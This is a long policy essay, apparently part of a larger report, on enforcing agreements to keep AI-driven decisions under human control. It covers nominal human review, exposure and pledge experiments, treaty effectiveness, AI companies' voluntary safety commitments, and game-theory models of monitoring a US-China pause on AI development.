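Several lawyers writing in Just Security, an online journal on law and national security, are more ambitious. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) argue that the warnings of AI company leaders demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate the technology. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint in developing the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both countries. In the second part, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that constraints on development and deployment can be verified, reported and independently audited. If so, regulators on both sides could obtain the evidence for a case, though the anti-bribery record gives mixed grounds for hope that they would prosecute.

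Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that American states have a political opening, and a moral duty, to protect their citizens from AI unless Congress acts. State laws would also help a restraint agreement because a president who wanted to spare a favoured company could tell federal prosecutors to drop a case, but couldn't give that order to state attorneys general. California passed a law on audit standards for AI in September 2026, according to The News International. Congress could still override such laws, and Duball notes that it has already tried.

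### When the government is the violator

Governments sometimes act against their most valuable firms. For 18 days in June 2026, US government action kept two of America's most capable AI models unavailable worldwide, as Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. But a government seems much less likely to prosecute a firm for delegation that the government considers useful, and less likely still to prosecute its own armed forces.

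In the air-defence case, the officers who connected the software would probably have been following orders. The government that gave the orders would also employ the prosecutors and decide which records were secret. Military rules on autonomous weapons tend to allow exceptions. The Pentagon's 2023 directive, for example, requires senior officials to review many such weapons before development and again before use, but it lets the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive the review in cases of urgent military need. A government that feared it was falling behind its rival could easily declare such a need.

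A legislature has better tools than a prosecutor here. It can refuse to pay for any network that lacks a working approval step, and it can question commanders about the logs in closed hearings. This requires a legislature independent of the government, which the United States has and China doesn't.

Governments can also change the law. The American pause on bribery cases took one signature, and the European postponement took one amendment. But changing a law in public takes time and gives a rival notice. If a parliament has to debate for three months before its air force can automate, the rival has longer to respond. A domestic statute may therefore be more useful as an early warning than as a threat of punishment, at least where the government can't suspend it overnight.

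### Approval in name only

A firm or ministry that wants to delegate may not need to break or repeal the law, because it can keep a person in place to approve whatever the software recommends. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months after software flagged a mismatch between the diagnosis and the treatment. A doctor formally made every decision but, by ProPublica's account, spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. Cigna disputed the account and described the software as a simple tool for speeding up payments.

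Reviewers with more time may not do much better. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Some lacked time, and some worried about justifying a change to their supervisors.

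A low rate of changes doesn't prove that the review is empty, because the software may usually be right. If it made mistakes in 0.5% of cases, clerks who changed 0.58% might be catching every mistake. If it made mistakes in 2% of cases, they would be catching at most 29% of them. A regulator therefore has to know how often the software is wrong, which is hard to establish when there is no agreed right answer.

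Courts can sometimes look past a person's formal sign-off and consider whether software effectively made the decision. EU data protection law generally protects people from important decisions that software makes alone. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only produced scores and that the banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Truthful records of how often a bank departed from the score would make this test much easier to apply.

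A statute could also require direct tests of the reviewers. Airport security software inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether the screeners notice them. A bank regulator could plant loan applications that the software is known to misjudge, and an air force could plant similar cases in its drills. The law would require reviewers to catch a minimum share of these errors, which is harder to fake than a signature. The test would become less informative as AI improved, since people who catch obvious planted errors might still miss the subtle ones that good software makes.

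In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight they require, and that the policies make faulty software look acceptable. Green would make the government agency prove, before using the software, that it suits the decision and that human oversight works. For air defence, a government would have to show that officers can catch the software's mistakes within ninety seconds. If they can't, the government could keep its promise of human oversight only by keeping the software out of the decision, which is a much deeper commitment than most governments have in mind when they make that promise.

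## Does exposure change behaviour when no penalty follows?

A government that orders its own air force to automate has little reason to fear prosecution at home, but it may still want to avoid the embarrassment of being found out. The case for exposure depends partly on how much governments want to avoid that embarrassment.

Exposure alone can change behaviour in small matters. Before a 2006 primary election, Gerber, Green and Larimer sent letters to thousands of Michigan households (*Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*, 2008). One version listed which people in the neighbourhood had voted in earlier elections and promised an updated list afterwards. About 38% of the people who got this letter voted, compared with 30% of those who got nothing. But voting takes only half an hour, and a government has far more at stake when it decides whether to automate an air-defence network. Automation gains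 it almost a minute and a half in a clash that could decide a war, and it may put up with a lot of embarrassment for that.

### Grades that cost nothing

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested disapproval on a promise that cost more to keep. They put 195 German students into groups of five. Each student had 5 black chips worth 10 cents each and 15 red chips worth €1 each, and could keep them or contribute them to the group. Every chip contributed paid each group member 5 cents. The group also faced a catastrophe that would cost each member €20. The catastrophe was certain if the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, and each chip beyond that cut the risk by two percentage points.

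Once a group had passed 50 chips, contributing a red chip cost a player €1 and brought back 45 cents, 5 cents from the chip's return and 40 cents from the lower risk. The group as a whole gained €2.25. The group therefore did best if everyone contributed, but each player did better by holding back.

The players set a target for the group, pledged individual amounts, and then contributed in two stages. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. In three of the four conditions, the players also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), the scale they knew from school. Some groups did this after the pledges, some halfway through the contributions, and some at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

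Groups that expected grades at the end contributed the most, 19% more than the ungraded groups. Their average risk of catastrophe was 62%, compared with 84% without grades. With only about ten groups in each condition, this difference was not statistically significant by the usual standards (P = 0.112). Grading at the two earlier points made no detectable difference to contributions.

Grading affected players' promises more than their contributions. Targets rose significantly in two of the three graded conditions, and pledges rose at least slightly in all three. Barrett and Dannenberg found that grading affected contributions only by raising targets. Higher targets led to higher pledges, and players contributed more when they had pledged more or expected more from the others. But a high pledge didn't guarantee a high contribution. Among the groups graded at the end, one contributed 25 chips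 and another 95.

Detection was truthful in all four conditions, because every player saw every pledge and contribution after each stage. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding open disapproval to exposure. It can't show how behaviour under exposure differs from behaviour under secrecy, although the 84% risk in the ungraded groups suggests that accurate information alone was far from enough.

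The players were also strangers whom the others knew only by a letter from A to E. In *Public Goods Experiments Without Confidentiality* (2004), Andreoni and Petrie found that people gave considerably more when the others could see their photographs beside the amounts. The experiment with grades may therefore understate how much governments and large companies mind disapproval, since they would be known by name. It may also overstate it, since institutions don't feel embarrassment as people do.

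### Promises that are easy to keep

*Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025) reports a later experiment that added fines. The 371 participants, recruited in Singapore, played 18 rounds in groups of three. Each player chose how much to produce, from 0 to 40 units, and earned 12 tokens a unit unless a disaster wiped out the round's earnings. The risk of disaster rose with the square of the group's total output, from 25% at 50 units to 100% at 100 units. The group did best if each player produced 19.2 units, but players who looked only to their own earnings would produce 25.8.

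After three ordinary rounds, some groups could make agreements. The players pledged upper limits on their own output, voted on the set of pledges, and then decided individually whether to join. In some of these groups, a player who joined and then exceeded the pledge paid 8 tokens for each extra unit, and the members shared the proceeds. The fine was well chosen because, at the output level best for the group, it cancelled the gain from producing one more unit. That unit earned a player about 5.3 tokens, and the fine also cost about 5.3 tokens after the player got a third of it back.

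Players in some groups also rated one another. After each round, they could award up to three reputation points to whichever of the other two members they preferred, at the other's expense. At the end, the researchers had a tree planted in the name of whoever had the most points.

| Condition | Average output | Players who joined | Pledges below the player's earlier output | Pledges kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
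| No agreement | 23.5 | – | – | – |
| Ratings only | 23.2 | – | – | – |
| Pledges | 23.6 | 85% | 33% | 90% |
| Pledges and ratings | 23.5 | 89% | 16% | 94% |
| Pledges and fines | 24.0 | 80% | 19% | 98% |
| Pledges, fines and ratings | 23.6 | 67% | 13% | 96% |

None of the four agreements reduced output. Players kept at least nine pledges in ten, but the average pledge was a limit of 25 or 26 units, which was more than they produced without any agreement. Fines made players keep their pledges more often but had no effect on output, because players could avoid them by promising little or by not joining. This is a small-scale example of the depth argument, since an inspector who checked only whether pledges were kept would judge all four agreements successful.

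The ratings did no better than the fines. Players used them to express disapproval, giving fewer points to those who produced more. But players who lost points did not cut their output, once Del Ponte and colleagues allowed for the tendency of unusually high output to fall anyway. Ratings may even have made players more cautious about what they promised, since ambitious pledges fell from 33% to 16% when ratings accompanied them. However, this result is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

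In both experiments, people who expected others to judge them changed their promises more readily than their behaviour. Students who were about to receive grades pledged more, while players who competed for reputation over many rounds seem to have pledged less. The second setting is closer to a lasting agreement between states, where a government has time to learn that modest promises are safer.

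### Letting the other side call off the deal

A third experiment seems to contradict the first two. Lippert and Tremewan (2021), in *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, had 310 people play in pairs, with a new partner in each of 20 rounds. Each player had 12 tokens, and each token contributed paid 0.75 to both players. Contributions averaged 2.6 tokens in the ordinary version. In the version with review, players made pledges, looked at each other's, and voted. If both accepted, the pledges took effect automatically, and if either refused, both kept their 12 tokens. Contributions in this version averaged 5.5 tokens, even counting the 30% of rounds in which somebody refused, and were sustained for all 20 rounds.

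But "review" here means a veto. Suppose one player pledges all 12 tokens and the other only 6. If both accept, the generous player ends up with 13.5 tokens and the other with 19.5. Refusing reduces the generous player's payoff by 1.5 tokens and the other's by 7.5, so the generous player can penalise the other at a fairly small loss. Accepted pledges were also binding, so the experiment doesn't test whether people keep their word when others are watching.

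Lippert and Tremewan's experiment suggests a use for truthful AI systems before an agreement begins. They think the veto worked because people who cooperate only if their partner does could test the partner without risk. Two governments could do something similar if each published a list of what it was prepared to keep under human control, and neither had to return anything to human control until both had accepted the lists. They would still need a way to make the accepted terms take effect automatically, as the laboratory software did.

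*Covenants With and Without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) found that talking helps people cooperate even without penalties. Groups of eight drew on a shared resource that, like a fishing ground, loses value when people overuse it. Groups that couldn't communicate achieved about 21% of the possible gains. One conversation raised this to about 55%, and a conversation before every round raised it to about 73%, although players saw only the group's total and couldn't tell who had broken the agreement. Groups that could fine but not talk did badly, because players spent nearly everything they gained on fining one another. Groups that talked once and chose to have fines did best, achieving about 90% after subtracting the cost of the fines.

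Masclet and colleagues compared fines with free messages of disapproval in 2003. According to Del Ponte and colleagues, disapproval raised contributions at first, but its effect soon faded, while the effect of fines lasted longer. Later experiments found anything from a modest benefit to none. In one of them, letting people express both approval and disapproval worked better than allowing only disapproval, which fits the managerial school's preference for encouragement.

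For a restraint agreement, the fading matters more than the initial effect. Disapproval might delay automation by some months, which could be valuable if the parties used the time to negotiate something stronger, but it is a poor basis for a promise that has to last decades.

### What the record of treaties shows

Students with a few euros at stake are very different from governments, but researchers have also studied hundreds of real agreements. For a synthesis published in 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues went through 24,096 records, found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties, and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims.

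Poirier and Hoffman's synthesis, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, found some evidence that treaties in the other fields, which include security and the environment, did better if they had enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight bodies and transparency rules had no association with success. But it also found larger effects when researchers measured them at signing rather than at ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman take this to mean that treaties work mainly through the social pressure and shared expectations that build up during negotiations.

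At first sight the two findings conflict, because no one can impose a treaty's sanctions before the treaty is in force. They come from different comparisons, however. One compares treaties that have penalties with treaties that don't, and the other compares moments in the life of a treaty. Both could be true for at least two reasons:

- Governments may act early because they expect penalties later. A ministry that knows it will face fines in three years has reason to start changing its practices when its minister signs.
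- Negotiating about penalties may sort out who is serious. A government that accepts them has probably already decided to comply, and its rivals learn this during the talks.

Penalties would strengthen a promise about delegation if the first explanation is right. If the second is right, nobody meant to keep the promise, and penalties would achieve little except perhaps to stop some governments from signing.

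The synthesis doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Governments choose which treaties get penalties, as Downs and colleagues pointed out, so treaties with enforcement may differ from the rest in many other ways. Hoffman's team also had to put outcomes as different as child labour and pollution on one scale, and used Z-statistics, which divide an estimate by its margin of uncertainty. A small effect in a huge dataset can therefore score as high as a large effect in a small one, so the pooled results are a better guide to whether treaties work than to how well they work.

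The poor results of transparency rules are also weaker evidence against truthful detection than they look. Under most such rules, governments report on themselves, and the reports are often late or incomplete, as they were under the Montreal Protocol. No treaty in the synthesis had an accurate record of every decision, which would be a much more demanding kind of transparency.

A promise without penalties may do harm. Poirier and Hoffman identify the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child as the treaty with the most harmful measured effects, including more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that little will happen if they don't comply. A government could sign a compact on human control of AI for the same reason. Accurate detection of violations would make it harder for that government to pretend to comply,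 provided that somebody read the reports.

### The chemical industry's code

Companies have also made agreements without explicit penalties. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. The industry's American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a code of environmental and safety practices that its members had to adopt. For its first decade or so, the programme had no explicit sanctions for members that ignored it.

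In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members of Responsible Care with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that American factories must report to a public register. They found that members had improved no faster than the other companies and, if anything, more slowly. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, even in a powerful association whose members watch one another.

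A later review, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004), discusses three problems with such programmes that also apply to promises about delegation. The worst performers may have the most reason to join, because they most need a good reputation. Members can make less effort once they have that reputation. Companies that stay outside still benefit if the industry's reputation recovers.

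The public register let anyone look up a particular factory's emissions, whether or not its owner had signed the code, so both groups were exposed. The whole industry was also getting cleaner, mainly through public pressure and more efficient production, according to Lenox's comments in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Exposure may therefore have improved everyone's behaviour somewhat, and the promise may have added nothing. For delegation, this would favour a public record of which decisions each company leaves to AI, even if the companies never agreed to limit them.

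The association later replaced the codes and introduced a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King explains in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that more effective programmes tend to combine independent checks with pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. Truthful AI systems could do the checking, but the pressure would still have to come from people who could hurt the company.

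### How AI companies have kept their promises

AI companies have made many voluntary commitments since 2023, and outsiders have begun to assess whether they keep them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored 16 companies on whether public evidence up to the end of 2024 showed they had met them. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI at 83% and Apple at 13%. On protecting the files that contain a trained model, 11 of the 16 scored zero.

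A zero means only that Wang and colleagues didn't find enough public evidence. A company might protect its models well and prefer not to say how. We also can't tell from the scores whether the promise changed anything, because a company may have been doing the same things before it signed. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores. Exposure could explain this, since they are among the most closely watched AI companies, but they are also among the richest and have whole departments for publishing this kind of evidence.

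At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies each made a more specific promise, to publish a framework explaining which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do about them. Eight had not done so by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Few violations are easier to detect than a missing document, and everyone could see which companies hadn't published one.

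The frameworks that did appear are hard to hold anyone to. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, judged many of their commitments too vague to determine whether a company had kept them. They can also change. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through successive versions of the frameworks and found 306 that had changed in substance. About 75% of these changes weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. (Companies also added 173 new commitments, which this percentage leaves out.)

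Zhu then checked whether readers of the company's own account of the revision would learn that a commitment had changed, and in which direction. They would not have learned this for 70% of the weakened commitments and 52% of the strengthened ones. For example, Google DeepMind once set a threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version referred to "historical rates" and dropped the "2x", while the company described its capability levels as sharper in the announcement.

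Zhu infers no intent from this. Part of the gap comes from a strict standard, because many accounts mentioned the general kind of change without listing the specific change. Zhu and several language models did all the coding, so a second human reader might classify some cases differently. But honest reporting offers no protection when the promise itself changes. If a ministry's rule requires officers to spend at least sixty seconds on each interception, an AI system can report every approval that takes two seconds. If the ministry rewrites the rule to require "appropriate attention", the same system may truthfully report full compliance. A treaty has an advantage over a company's published policy because no party can rewrite it alone, though parties can still change how they interpret it.

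Publicity has not stopped companies from retreating on the promises that would restrict them most. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if specified danger thresholds were reached. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the panel's complaint about "moving the goalposts" and notes that several panel members have long shared the institute's concerns. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the companies' grades were already influencing their internal discussions. That may be true, but nobody knows how far the companies would have retreated without the grades.

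Outside attention does seem to get procedural steps from companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories of September's White House accord have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Hiring an auditor costs a company far less than pausing a model. In early December, several of the same companies also signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments on "human-centred" AI (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). It is too early to know whether they will keep them.

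### When publicity spreads violations

Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) that exposing a violation can do harm. Other governments learn that the rule is weaker than they thought, and in matters of security the violation may also frighten them. If nobody punishes the violator, some of them may decide to break the rule too. Carnegie and Carson use this to explain why the United States has sometimes kept quiet about other countries' nuclear activities. In 1969, for instance, Henry Kissinger advised President Nixon that Washington should at least want to keep Israel's nuclear weapons from becoming an established international fact.

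Exposing one violation could quickly lead to others. Suppose ten states promise to keep their air defences under human control. The first will cheat whatever the others do. The second will keep its promise only if it knows of no violations, the third will tolerate one, the fourth two, and so on up to the tenth, which will tolerate eight. If the first state cheats in secret, the other nine keep their promise. But if an honest AI system tells everyone, the second state follows, then the third, until all ten have automated their air defences.

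The chain of violations is easily broken, though. If the second state tolerated one violation without cheating itself, only the first would ever cheat. The effect of publicity therefore depends on how many violations the least tolerant members will accept before they cheat too, which nobody can tell from the text of a treaty.

Something similar happened in the laboratory in Lippert and Tremewan's ordinary game, where players received full information about their partners after every round and contributions fell steeply over the 20 rounds. The usual explanation is that many people cooperate only if others do, and cut back when they see others giving less than they had hoped. Visitors to Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park reacted in much the same way to signs that Cialdini and colleagues describe in *Managing Social Norms for Persuasive Impact* (2006). Visitors stole about 8% of the pieces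 of fossil wood the researchers had marked when the sign emphasised that many past visitors had taken wood, and under 2% when it simply asked them not to.

The assurance game from the second section carries the same risk. In that game, a state kept its promise if it thought its rival was at least 44% likely to do the same. Truthful reports sustain such an agreement while both states comply, but reporting a single violation can end it. The injured state is still better off knowing, because it can protect itself, but ending the agreement harms anyone who would have been safer if it had lasted.

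One response is to limit who receives the reports. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, American and Soviet officials discussed suspected violations in a private commission, which gave the accused side a chance to explain or stop before the matter became a public confrontation. AI witnesses could likewise report first to the two governments concerned. But privacy removes the pressure from voters, campaign groups and third countries that much of the case for exposure depends on. Private reporting probably makes more sense for air defence, where frightened neighbours are the main danger, than for bank loans or welfare claims.

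### What would settle the question for delegation

None of these experiments asked anyone to keep decisions away from software, and none of the agreements had a monitor whose reports were always accurate. In a much closer test, teams could run simulated air defences and promise to judge each aircraft themselves. In every round, they would choose whether to keep that promise or switch on faster software that sometimes starts a war by mistake. In some groups the rival would learn nothing about the choice, in others it would receive an accurate report, and in the rest it would receive the report and be able to impose a fine. Comparing the first two conditions would show the effect of accurate reports without a penalty, which the experiments with grades and ratings did not test.

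The researchers should also make the software's advantage small for some teams and large for others, to find the point at which embarrassment no longer keeps teams to their promise. They should write the promise for half the groups, because players who write their own may choose one they can keep without giving anything up.

Such an experiment would have to be large. Group totals in the study with chips had a standard deviation of perhaps 20 chips, and the 19% increase was about 11 chips. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, researchers would need around 50 groups in each condition, roughly five times as many as Barrett and Dannenberg had.

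A regulator could test this on firms. It could require every bank to record who decides each loan, publish the records of a randomly chosen half of the banks, and leave fines unchanged for all. It would then measure how many planted errors the human reviewers catch, because a bank that fears embarrassment could easily collect more signatures without reviewing loans more carefully.

Nobody can randomise states in this way, but negotiators could arrange for reports to begin a year or two before any penalties apply. If delegation fell in that period, the cause might be exposure or the approaching penalties. Separating the two effects would require some agreements that never included penalties.

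## Is a return to open competition penalty enough?

When one side breaks an agreement between rivals, the other can stop complying too. This penalty, known as reciprocity, is available even if the agreement doesn't mention it. It needs no court, tariff or council vote, so it is the natural fallback for an agreement that has none of these. It deters a violator only if the violator would rather keep the agreement than compete openly and the other side responds in time.

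### The weight of next year

Scholars of international relations have long used the repeated prisoner's dilemma to study how states with no authority above them might cooperate, as O'Neill (1990) describes in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*. The air-defence game shows how it works. Suppose the two states play the game every year. Each keeps its promise as long as the other does, and after any violation both compete openly for good. A cheat then gets 3.2 in the first year and 1.0 in every later year, while honest states get 2.5 each every year. If δ is the weight a government gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's, keeping the promise is at least as good as cheating when

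The inequality 2.5 / (1 − δ) ≥ 3.2 + 1.0 × δ / (1 − δ) holds when δ ≥ (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 0.32.

This matches the 32% chance of detection that deterred cheating in the one-round game, because a loss that a government discounts to a third of its size deters it about as much as a loss it has a one-in-three chance of suffering.

The weight δ covers both impatience and the chance that the rivalry ends. If a government values next year's payoff at 95% of this year's and sees a 90% chance that the rivalry will still exist by then, its δ is about 0.86. If its rival took k years to respond to cheating, the government would keep its promise as long as δ^k was at least 0.32, which holds for delays of up to seven years. But if the government saw an even chance each year that AI would settle the rivalry, its δ would be about 0.48, and a two-year delay would be enough to make cheating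 worthwhile.

The penalty doesn't have to be permanent. If one year of open competition is followed by a return to restraint, a government that cheats gains 0.7 now but loses 1.5 next year, which is enough to deter any government with a δ of at least 0.47. A temporary penalty is also safer, because a single misjudgment could destroy the agreement if the penalty were permanent.

These results depend on two generous assumptions: that the cheat's lead disappears as soon as the rival responds, and that a year of cheating never lets the cheat win outright. Reciprocity also can't create restraint where none exists, because a state that expects its rival to compete does best by competing too.

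### Deciding when to retaliate

Retaliation is harder when the evidence is uncertain. Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, examined what an agreement needs in order to survive without a third-party enforcer when verification is imperfect. He found several paradoxes, including that countries use verification technology less often as it gets better.

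Suppose, using the air-defence payoffs, that an inspection lowers the inspecting state's payoff by 0.02 and finds half of all violations. If the state inspected every year, its rival would never cheat and the state would be inspecting for nothing, but if it never inspected, the rival would always cheat. In equilibrium, the state inspects in 64% of years, which gives the required 32% chance of detection, and the rival cheats in 10% of years, just often enough to make inspections worthwhile. If inspections found every violation, the state would need to inspect in only 32% of years, and cheating would fall to 5%. If AI systems reported continuously, governments would not have to choose when to inspect. Officials would still have to study the reports, and they would probably do so less carefully as violations became rarer.

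Monitoring can also make cheating less useful. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) gives a framework that includes both this effect and the chance of detection. For example, a state that has to hide its automated network can't rehearse with it. If hiding the network reduced the payoff from undetected cheating from 3.2 to 2.9, the detection threshold would fall from 32% to 21%.

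Better verification may leave a government less sure what to do about a particular accusation. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) gives an example in which a poor test flags 30% of violations and wrongly flags 20% of honest behaviour. The other side cheats 53% of the time, and a flag has a 63% chance of being correct. With a much better test, which flags 76% of violations and only 10% of honest behaviour, cheating falls to 12% and the inspector is better off. But because cheating is now so rare, a flag has only a 50% chance of being correct.

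A government that retaliates on uncertain evidence might wreck an agreement that nobody has broken, but one that waits for certainty might never retaliate. Truthful detection probably helps reciprocity most by ruling out false alarms.

Other causes of needless retaliation would remain. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) distinguishes between uncertainty about a rival's aims or strength, a mistaken view of what the rival did, and differing interpretations of the same act. An AI witness could correct a mistaken view, for instance by reporting that a local commander had automated a missile battery without orders. It couldn't prove that the government's intentions were peaceful or settle what counts as human control.

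### A response window that shrinks

Gan's pause model, the source of the air-defence payoffs, also shows how the time available for a response changes. In the model, a leader and a follower six months behind it have both stopped developing more capable AI. If the follower secretly resumes, it needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, not six, because 81% of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this contribution shrinks as the gap closes. The leader therefore has 12 months to respond before it loses its lead.

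Monitoring produces truthful findings, but at random times. If findings about a cheat arrive at an average rate of m a month, the chance of at least one within a window of w months is

1 − e^(−mw).

Deterrence requires the chance of detection to be at least 32%, which means that m × w must be at least 0.383. With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032 a month, or one finding every 31 months on average. A system that meets this low standard would deter a government that weighs the odds, but a government that cheated anyway would still escape detection 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take a finding about every five months on average.

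The leader must also be willing to resume development after a finding. Resuming costs money and makes catastrophe more likely, but the leader recovers a share of control over the outcome. By Gan's figures, the recovered control is worth 1.2 and the costs and added danger total 0.8, so the threat to resume is credible.

Both countries must also agree to pay for the monitoring. A mutual pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, and monitoring costs each 27 times m. They will therefore pay for at most 0.056 findings a month, or one every 18 months. This rate can deter cheating only if the window is at least 6.89 months.

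During the pause, the window gets shorter even though neither country's AI improves. Computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a follower that starts cheating later catches up faster.

| Months into the pause | Response window, in months | Average time between findings needed to deter cheating | Value of the pause to each country after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 31 months | 1.64 |
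| 6 | 10.25 | 27 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 months | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0 to each country, so by month 24 both would rather race than pay for enough monitoring to prevent cheating. Cooperation can be sustained until month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8, after which the planned 36-month pause would end before a country that cheated could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation can't start.

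A slow response also shortens the agreement's life. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme after a finding, cooperation ends at month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. It lasts until month 25.5 if the two countries also promise to do the same amount of safety research and can verify it, because the pause is then worth more to both. Gan proposes the model as a test for agreements such as the five-year pause between the United States and China planned by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the main example, cooperation lasts less than a third of that time.

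### When neither side has a clear lead

The more alike two countries are, the less time each has to respond. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader can catch up in 4.4 months through its own research. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either side will pay for.

If the two countries are level, even a day of secret work puts the country that cheats ahead, so the useful question is how large a lead must be to be decisive. Gan measures this lead in months of progress at full speed.

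| Rivals | Window at the start, in months | Cooperation lasts until |
|---|---|---|
| Follower six months behind, relying mostly on the leader's ideas | 12.0 | month 18.9 |
| Follower six months behind, with the leader's computing power | 4.4 | never starts |
| Level, and a 6-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | never starts |
| Level, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | month 12.4 |
| Level, and an 18-month lead is decisive | 18.0 | month 22.8 |

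Halving the cost of monitoring reduces the shortest workable window to 3.45 months, so an agreement with the well-equipped follower could at least begin. If the leader would get 55% of the control in an open race instead of half, cooperation ends at month 10.8, because the follower gains less from the pause and is more tempted to cheat.

### How far to trust the dates

The dates are illustrative, as are the payoffs used to derive them. Gan also assumes the monitoring cost, the growth of computing power and the 12-month window in which the follower can respond if the leader cheats. The follower's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from judgments by the AI Futures Project. The game covers one round of decisions at a time, so it leaves out the future rounds that helped sustain restraint in the repeated game.

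The game's most questionable assumption may be that a cheat wins if it gets ahead, even temporarily. In the model's simulation of AI progress, the follower overtakes the leader if it cheats from the start and the leader does nothing for 36 months. But the leader then restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6, because it does research much faster. Cheating benefits the cheat as much as the game assumes only if a temporary lead is very valuable in itself, for instance because the cheat can use it in a war.

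Whether the window shrinks depends less on these choices. In every variant that starts with a window, the window is shorter by month 24.

The cost of monitoring may be especially hard to estimate. Arms inspectors use physical measurements that experts can check independently, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nothing comparable yet exists for detecting harm from AI systems before it happens. If honest AI systems reported every violation at once and for free, the limit on what countries will pay for monitoring would no longer matter. An agreement could then last as long as the window left enough time to respond and the injured side was willing to do so.

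### Is the bet really free?

Iklé objects that a restorative response lets a country cheat with nothing to lose. This is true only of a government that cares little for the agreement, and such a government will also pay for very little monitoring. If one country values mutual restraint at 1.2 and its other payoffs stay the same, it gains only 0.2 from the agreement, and the shortest workable window rises from 6.89 months to about 27 years. Free and immediate detection would solve this problem if a response always followed, because even this government prefers restraint, at 1.2, to open competition, at 1.0. It would not help with a government that values restraint at less than 1.0.

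Reciprocity also fails when open competition is so dangerous that the cheated side won't return to it. The main example assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but the chance is 80% in the scenario behind the model. At 80%, the leader would rather let the follower get ahead than join the race, so the follower faces no penalty if it is caught cheating. The leader's threat to race becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous, and cooperation then lasts only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is only 28%, the threat is credible from the start, but avoiding the race is worth so little that cooperation ends almost immediately.

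A restorative response therefore works best when open competition is clearly worse than restraint but still bearable. Governments may find it hard to tell whether this is the case, since experts disagree widely about how dangerous an AI race would be.

### Punishing delegation with delegation

Nobody has tested reciprocity in an agreement on delegation, so applying these results to one requires inference. The strongest argument for reciprocity is that states could respond quickly. A country that pauses AI development may need months to restart, but a state that has already built and tested an automated air-defence network might be able to switch it on within hours. If reports are truthful and immediate, the violator's advantage could be very brief.

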